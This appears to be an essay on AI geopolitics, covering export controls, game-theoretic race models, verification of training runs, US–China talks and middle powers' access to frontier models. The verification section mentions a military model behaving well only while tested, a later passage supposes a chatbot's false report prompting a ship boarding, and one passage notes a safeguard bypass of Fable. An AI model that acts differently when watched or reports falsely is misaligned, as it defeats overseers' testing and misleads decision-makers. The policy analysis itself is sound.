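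Their main counterexample is Ukraine, whose forces use AI models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each piece of data, so a model with 10 million weights trained on 10 billion pieces of data would need 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too low, the model would still be far below the threshold.

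Such a model can change the cost of fighting, because a cheap drone that keeps working despite jamming may force the other side to fire a much more expensive interceptor. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. A navy would have good reason to fear that software, but training it would take too little computing power to exceed any chip threshold.

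They also blame thresholds for making policy unstable. Washington never defined which military uses it wanted to prevent, so it had no clear test for deciding whether to relax a rule. When the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and relations with other countries, not what buyers might do with the chips. The later approval of H200 sales similarly became a negotiation over business interests.

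This criticism is strongest against the claim that chip controls can keep AI out of war. It is weaker against the narrower claim that they slow the development of frontier models, because those models need enormous amounts of computing power. A country may reasonably restrict large computing clusters to slow frontier development and look for other ways to deal with drones.

Gupta and Reddie want controls to depend on what a system can do and how people intend to use it, with regularly updated tests for dangerous abilities. But their definition of weaponisation includes intentionally using AI to create "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover a program that helps an army repair its trucks sooner. Enforcing the controls would be even harder. If an official decided that a model trained on the Zhousidun dataset was a weapon, there would be no physical shipment to stop at the border,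 because the dataset and the model are both files.

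## Could rival powers agree on limits and check them?

A government can restrict its exports on its own, but that won't stop a rival that makes its own chips. To limit a rival's AI without force, the government needs the rival's agreement and a way to check compliance.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits for long-range missiles in the 1970s and were able to check them. Missiles were a fairly easy case because they sit unused. A government that scraps a hundred of them saves the upkeep and loses no income, but one that limits AI gives up revenue and research while the limit lasts. Inspectors can also count missiles in silos without learning much about the rest of the country. Inspecting a data centre could reveal far more, because it may be working for a bank, a hospital and an intelligence agency at the same time.

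### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited some of these technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains the difference by two features of the technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If that is hard, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more secrets a close inspection reveals.

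They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

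Missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans demanded inspections of both and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

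The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

Nuclear power stations are hard to distinguish from the early stages of a weapons programme, but inspectors who visit a power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

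Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst category for arms control, with cyber weapons and drones. Only five of their 29 episodes are in that category, so the evidence is thin, but the reasoning fits what we know of data centres. They suggest that states should limit how others use AI instead of what AI others possess. But a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

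Rival powers may be able to agree on limits that apply only to the largest AI training runs. AI has countless uses, but very few organisations carry out these runs. An agreement limited to the runs would expose fewer secrets than one that covered every military use of AI.

### Three games

Whether two governments want an agreement depends on what they expect from racing. Game theorists represent these expectations as payoffs. The numbers below are one country's payoffs in each case, and only their order determines the type of game.

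| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The game fits a government that thinks a lead is valuable, being behind is intolerable, and a race is expensive but survivable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from this game. In its model, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other.

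In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game fits the belief that two countries racing would neglect safety and cause a disaster worse than coming second, while a single leader would have time to be careful. A country should then hold back if it expects its rival to race, which on these numbers means it sees less than a one in three chance that the rival will hold back. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop, but if both commit to racing, they cause the disaster.

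In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Katzke and Futerman describe this trust dilemma, which fits the belief that even the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think AI competition resembles a stag hunt because both countries want to avoid mistakes such as overestimating a threat. This more modest reason is easier to accept, because a government can want to avoid an accidental war and still want to win the race.

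*A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a student essay, argues that the benefits and harms each side expects from AI determine which game they are playing. Those expectations may differ. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, dependence on chatbots and social unrest. If China sees a prisoner's dilemma and the United States sees a stag hunt, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States will race because China does. Convincing Americans of the danger would then not stop the race unless the Chinese government was also convinced.

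The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. This is true in a stag hunt if both sides have enough confidence in each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, puts the same condition on restraint. Restraint is not rational in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but it can be when states deal with each other for decades.

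### Restraint over many rounds

Suppose two countries play the prisoner's dilemma above again and again. Each holds back until the other cheats, and then races for good. Let *w* be the weight a country puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if leaders are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round. Holding back is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

and cheating is worth

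5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

If a government cares about the next round at least half as much as this one (*w* ≥ 0.5), holding back is at least as good for it as breaking the agreement, so it will keep the agreement even if it doesn't trust the other side's good intentions.

If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice. The condition becomes *w*² ≥ 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.71. With four unseen rounds, it must be at least about 0.84. A country with a *w* of 0.9 would still keep the agreement if cheating stayed hidden for six rounds, but not for seven. Inspectors therefore have some time to catch a violation, as long as they catch it before the gains from cheating outweigh the later punishment.

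All this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater. Let *e* be the chance that one round of cheating brings a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later round. Restraint now requires

*w* × (1 − *e*) ≥ 0.5

If *e* is 25 per cent, a government will cheat unless *w* is at least 0.67. If *e* is above 50 per cent, even a perfectly patient government will cheat. In Root's model, repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control.

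An agreement is therefore most likely when neither side expects to win outright. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the existing balance. *Before parity*, in China Books Review, is less hopeful, concluding from nuclear history that serious talks on control will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. China's lag of about seven months may be short enough to persuade American leaders who expect slow progress to negotiate, but not those who think seven months could decide everything.

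### What inspectors could see

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes how a checkable agreement might work. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and ban undeclared runs of that size. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access when the two didn't match. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

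The largest training runs are visible because of their size. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 32,000 of these chips, plus a building and power supply large enough for them. A run a hundredth of that size needs about 320 chips, which could fit in an ordinary server room.

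Checking what known chips are doing requires other tools. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the start-up Lucid Computing is building software that runs in a protected part of the chip and reports only whether the chip is training a model or running an approved one. Another company, Amodo Design, repeats parts of a data centre's work and compares the results with its records. Neither method can find a data centre that inspectors don't know about, so verification would also require intelligence and protection for whistleblowers.

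Algorithms are much harder to check. If a laboratory finds a method that needs only a third of the computation, a training run at the legal limit can produce a model that used to require three times that limit, with no change visible from outside. Later use is also hard to check. A company could declare a model and train it within the rules, and an army could then use a few chips to adapt it for cyberattacks.

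Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares checking a military AI model with enforcing a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement of a model's weights shows whether it would escalate a conflict or disobey an order. Tests help, but a model may behave well only while someone is testing it.

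IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* objects that people exaggerate how easy it was to inspect nuclear weapons. American and Russian inspectors never saw each other's whole arsenals, and even partial inspections took decades to negotiate. The article argues that the main obstacle to checking AI is a lack of political will, and that countries could start by submitting their riskiest models for testing. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete verification, but it doesn't help with models that governments choose not to submit.

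### Lessons from the nuclear test ban

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

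The figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. If ten of 50 suspicious tremors in a year were tests, three random inspections would have about an even chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about an 81 per cent chance.

He warns of three problems with checking limits on AI, and thinks they make each other worse. Access that shows compliance also reveals things a rival could exploit, while limiting access leaves doubt about compliance. For example, a detailed log of a training run might prove that the run was legal but also reveal to a competitor how to train a model more cheaply. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect cheating, but also helps them work out secrets from the same records. Opponents at home can then use any remaining doubt to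 demand more inspections, which would expose more secrets.

Distrust of the verification tools adds to the problem. Free Times reports that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A Chinese official would have reason to ask whether an American device for checking chips could also disable them. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) advises against planning for the worst case and wants experts to do the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. He proposes an exchange between verification experts. If engineers from both countries helped design the tools, each country would have less reason to suspect a hidden function.

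### How a leader might reassure its rival

If one country gets far ahead anyway, it could try to show that it won't use its lead to destroy the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. It presents reassurance as a way for the United States to protect itself, since a frightened rival might start a preventive war.

A promise alone is weak for two reasons. First, AI might change the balance of power so much that today's incentives stop mattering. A $500 billion penalty for breaking a promise looks large now, but might look trivial to a government that could dominate the world. Second, governments change. If each presidential election has a 20 per cent chance of bringing in leaders who would exploit a lead in AI, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of the next three will.

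The United States could put its reputation at stake by making the promise publicly. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. They see more potential in measures that would make abuse difficult or impossible. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its models behave, build limits into the hardware, or change who can authorise the use of the most powerful systems. More speculative ideas include AI systems that degrade automatically. Most of these measures would still require the rival to check something inside an American laboratory.

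Complete reassurance may not be necessary. A rival may doubt that AI can bring decisive power, that the United States will get it, or that the Americans would abuse it. If Chinese leaders put the first two chances at 80 per cent each and the third at 70 per cent, they see about a 45 per cent chance of disaster. In the earlier sabotage example, an attack is worthwhile when this chance exceeds 40 per cent, so they would have a narrow case for attacking. If American measures reduce the third chance to 60 per cent, the chance of disaster falls to about 38 per cent and an attack is no longer worthwhile. Reassurance could therefore prevent a war between countries that still distrust each other, though it would do little for a rival that was sure of all three.

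*Before parity* suggests a smaller step that a rival could observe. When a new model is clearly more dangerous than existing ones, the country that built it would give defenders time to catch up, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview partly followed this approach, but Chinese officials resented having no access. A waiting period would reassure them only if the repairs made during it also reached the software that China uses.

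### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their leaders agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that each side already wanted this restraint for its own reasons, so they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Such an agreement needs little checking because both sides already want to follow it, but for the same reason it does little to change their behavior.

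Talks resumed under President Trump after he and President Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi came to Washington in September, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

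The agreement does not restrain development and has no verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstandings, rather than arms control. The best-known precedent is the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement.

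If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship last spring because of a chatbot's false report, American officials could have used a channel of this kind to explain the mistake before China drew its own conclusions, though China might not have believed them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement limits behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, but outsiders can hardly check who made a decision inside a command post. It also sets a low standard, since by the American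 account humans made the final decisions in the campaign that hit the school in Minab.

Competition continued alongside the talks. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same week, and Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect the contest for supremacy.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the world to slow AI development together until people understand the risks better. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to Chan. The Trump administration was hostile. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that administration adviser David Sacks said China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His claim about verification is plausible for algorithms and military use, but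 too strong for the largest training runs.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China is less likely to overtake a slower United States than is usually feared, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. If American companies worked at half speed and China kept its pace, a lead of six and a half months would disappear in 13 months. But the article estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or automated AI research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. The United States could then slow down somewhat without an agreement, although the estimate depends on how much Chinese companies could discover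 for themselves.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a joint slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade to bring China to a mutual agreement. A threat might get China to negotiate, but China would keep to the deal over time only if restraint remained better for it than cheating, so the terms would probably have to let China narrow the gap with the United States.

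Governments could also limit how capable AI systems become, rather than how fast companies develop them. They would then need a measure of capability that both sides accept.

One candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and the measure is attractive because it is a single number that laboratories can calculate in the same way.

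But a company could get around a limit on perplexity by submitting a version of its model made to predict badly. Perplexity also captures little of the skill a model gains from reinforcement learning, in which it improves at tasks through trial and error. A cap on total training computation would cover reinforcement learning, and inspectors could check it against the number of chips, but it would not account for gains from better algorithms.

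## What does the answer mean for countries without frontier AI?

Most countries have no frontier AI of their own to limit. They rent it from American companies or download it from Chinese ones, and run it mostly on imported chips. They have to decide what to buy from the United States and China, and what they need to be able to do without.

### Access as leverage

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states can coerce others through economic networks that depend on a few central hubs, such as those for payments or data. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). According to Geopolx's *Henry Farrell & Abraham Newman*, this requires legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions willing to use it.

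AI services give a state both kinds of control. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse, so a foreign ministry that uses Fable leaves a record of its questions with an American company. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) says that a government with legal authority over an AI company also has authority over its model, wherever the model runs. This is true of rented models, but not of weights already downloaded. Segal notes that companies could also cut off weaker states on their own initiative, for instance in a tax dispute.

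Dependence deepens as a country uses AI more. Let *G* be what it gains in a year from the best models compared with a fallback, *S* what it loses if the supplier cuts it off, and *u* the chance of that happening. Relying on the supplier is worthwhile when

(1 − *u*) × *G* > *u* × *S*

If *G* is 10 and *S* is 30, the country should accept up to a 25 per cent chance of a cut-off. Once its hospitals and banks have reorganised around the model, *S* might rise to 90, and the country should then accept no more than a 10 per cent chance. A supplier can also demand more from a customer who has more to lose. A tested fallback reduces *S*, and therefore the supplier's leverage.

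Forethought argues that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more an AI company loses by cutting it off. But a government may care less about lost sales than the company does.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In early June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to more countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone to ensure it complied.

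Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government imposed the controls after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws. About 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

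The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable had been available for only a few days and Anthropic's other models kept working. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was a response to a safety concern rather than a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and that the government used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available. Americans lost access too, which supports this reading. But allies learned that they could lose access to a model within hours, whatever the reason.

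In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). It reversed this in October. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that the administration had not published its framework for new models, and that outsiders could not tell whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

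### Could AI have a nuclear umbrella?

Japan, South Korea and most members of NATO have no nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to defend them, if necessary with its own. This "nuclear umbrella" can protect allies without nuclear weapons of their own, while most of AI's benefits go to whoever uses it. An AI power could still promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally, but existing alliances already provide for that. It would be more useful to promise access to its AI, help defending networks, or warnings of danger.

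A promise of access is the hardest to believe. Frenchmen doubted the nuclear umbrella during the Cold War because America might have lost its own cities by defending France, whereas an AI supplier's promise is doubtful because the supplier would lose so little by breaking it. The supplier is also most tempted to break it when a new model is most powerful. *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) compares this dependence with Britain's reliance on American support for its Trident nuclear missiles. But Britain could keep using its missiles for some time without that support, while a customer who rents a model can lose it the same day.

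Help with defence is more believable, because allies use much of the same software and a repair made for one protects the others. It also lasts, since flaws stay repaired after access ends. In two British government pilots, frontier AI identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. But allies may have to wait for this help. During the June cut-off, an American official said the model should stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

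A promise to share warnings is the easiest to keep, because sharing them takes little effort and the supplier rarely gains from an ally's ignorance of a common danger. Britain said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Its institute had tested Mythos, and other countries wanted to learn from the results. But Britain can warn others about a new American model only if it can test that model. A supplier may also withhold a warning that would reveal a flaw it wants to exploit.

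On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the materials and technology that AI needs. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories plan five working groups on subjects such as adopting AI and keeping it secure. None of the groups is about guaranteeing access to the best models, so the declaration falls far short of the AI equivalent of a nuclear umbrella.

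### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), argues that the right strategy depends mainly on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Together, these two factors produce four scenarios.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
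|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, American companies learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The American government then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models, and the world divides into countries with access to them and countries without it. A country's best protection may be to supply something the United States cannot easily replace.

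The other scenarios are less threatening. If the premium is small, a supplier has little leverage because customers can switch. The outcome then depends on how well a country uses AI, and fast progress leaves it less time to reorganise its firms and public services. If the premium is large and progress is slow, a country can be shut out of the best models but has more time to negotiate or find a substitute.

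Open models are about four to ten months behind and frontier AI is improving quickly, so the present seems to fall between Chokepoint World and Transform or Die. The premium also varies by task, and may be small for a tax office but large for an agency defending a power grid.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise governments to look for leverage in the supply chain, which would help in almost every scenario. Where the right choice is unclear, they recommend keeping options open, gathering information and hedging against the worst outcomes. They also favour some large bets, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But large bets often fail. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme from the same period to build computers for AI, had little commercial success. Leverage is also hard to acquire, since few countries have a company like ASML.

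### Four ways to get AI

The UAE is getting access to frontier AI by partnering with the United States, the leader in the field. It joined Pax Silica in early 2026 and plans to host a five-gigawatt AI campus with the United States, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). For comparison, Amazon and Anthropic's Project Rainier in Indiana runs the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors on about 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. With the same power per processor, the finished UAE campus could run about three million.

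Chatham House describes such alignment as fast and stable, but warns that the junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. The June order made no exception for Emiratis. Hosting the data centres gives the UAE some influence over the companies that use them, but not over the American law that governs those companies. It also creates targets, and Iran has threatened a $30 billion data centre there.

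Singapore's national AI programme used an open-weight model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, to build a 2025 version of Sea-Lion, its model for South-East Asian languages. At two bytes per weight, the model takes 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one Nvidia H100. According to ORF Middle East, a minister told Singapore's parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that people should not assume it would get early access to every frontier model.

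An open model also gives a country something to bargain with. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a credible threat to switch would get middle powers better terms. But the threat depends on how good the open models are, and their developers can stop releasing new ones. The country also still needs chips to run them. Relying on Chinese models replaces one foreign supplier with another, although the new supplier cannot switch off models it has already released.

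Canada has committed $2 billion to domestic AI infrastructure. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would buy at most 67,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or power. That many chips would be useful for research and public services, but the United States has more than five million. According to Just Security, American cloud companies, which are subject to American law, still operate key Canadian facilities. Domestic computers therefore don't guarantee independence, especially if their owner has no good model to run on them.

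The European Union is trying to pool resources. Its plan, published days before the cut-off, aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, and would triple data centre capacity in five to seven years. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has not confirmed how to finance it. Tripling capacity in six years means growing by about 20 per cent a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Part of that growth comes from better chips that can go into existing buildings, but Europe could still fall further behind even if it meets its target.

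Anton Leicht, a researcher at Carnegie, wants allied democracies to go further and build frontier models together. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. That is about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* compares the project to a warplane, which a government buys to have rather than to make a profit.

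Leicht expects the United States to resist with tariffs, limits on Nvidia chips or less intelligence sharing. He thinks the coalition would have to threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment in return, which would be deterrence by punishment from countries that don't yet have frontier AI. But withholding equipment would take effect slowly, because existing chip factories would keep running for a while without new machines, whereas the United States can cut off access to a model in an afternoon.

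### What to choose

If AI is mainly a source of power and its benefits come from wide use, a country should usually buy the best models it can get and concentrate on adopting them. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adoption is a race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. Trade gives the supplier a reason to keep selling, and open models limit what it can charge. It is then hard for a country to justify its own frontier project. But if the leader's growth compounds, $500 billion could be a low price for one.

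If AI is mainly a deterrent, a country needs systems that keep working when its supplier is unwilling to help, even if they are not the best. These could include open models on protected domestic computers, well-maintained networks and cheap drones. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wants France to treat AI as part of its sovereignty, as it did nuclear power. A country that trusts its ally to retaliate has less need for independent systems, though it still has to secure its own networks.

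Buying access to AI makes least sense for deterrence. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that leaders who expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage will guard it from third countries as well as rivals. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht thinks that economic ties are enough while AI is mostly civilian, but that countries will need strategic leverage once they depend on near-frontier models for defence.

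Pooling works better for some kinds of deterrence than for others. Allies can easily share warnings, repairs and the cost of computers. A joint system for retaliation would need someone with the authority to use it, and an attacker might doubt that a dozen governments would agree in time.
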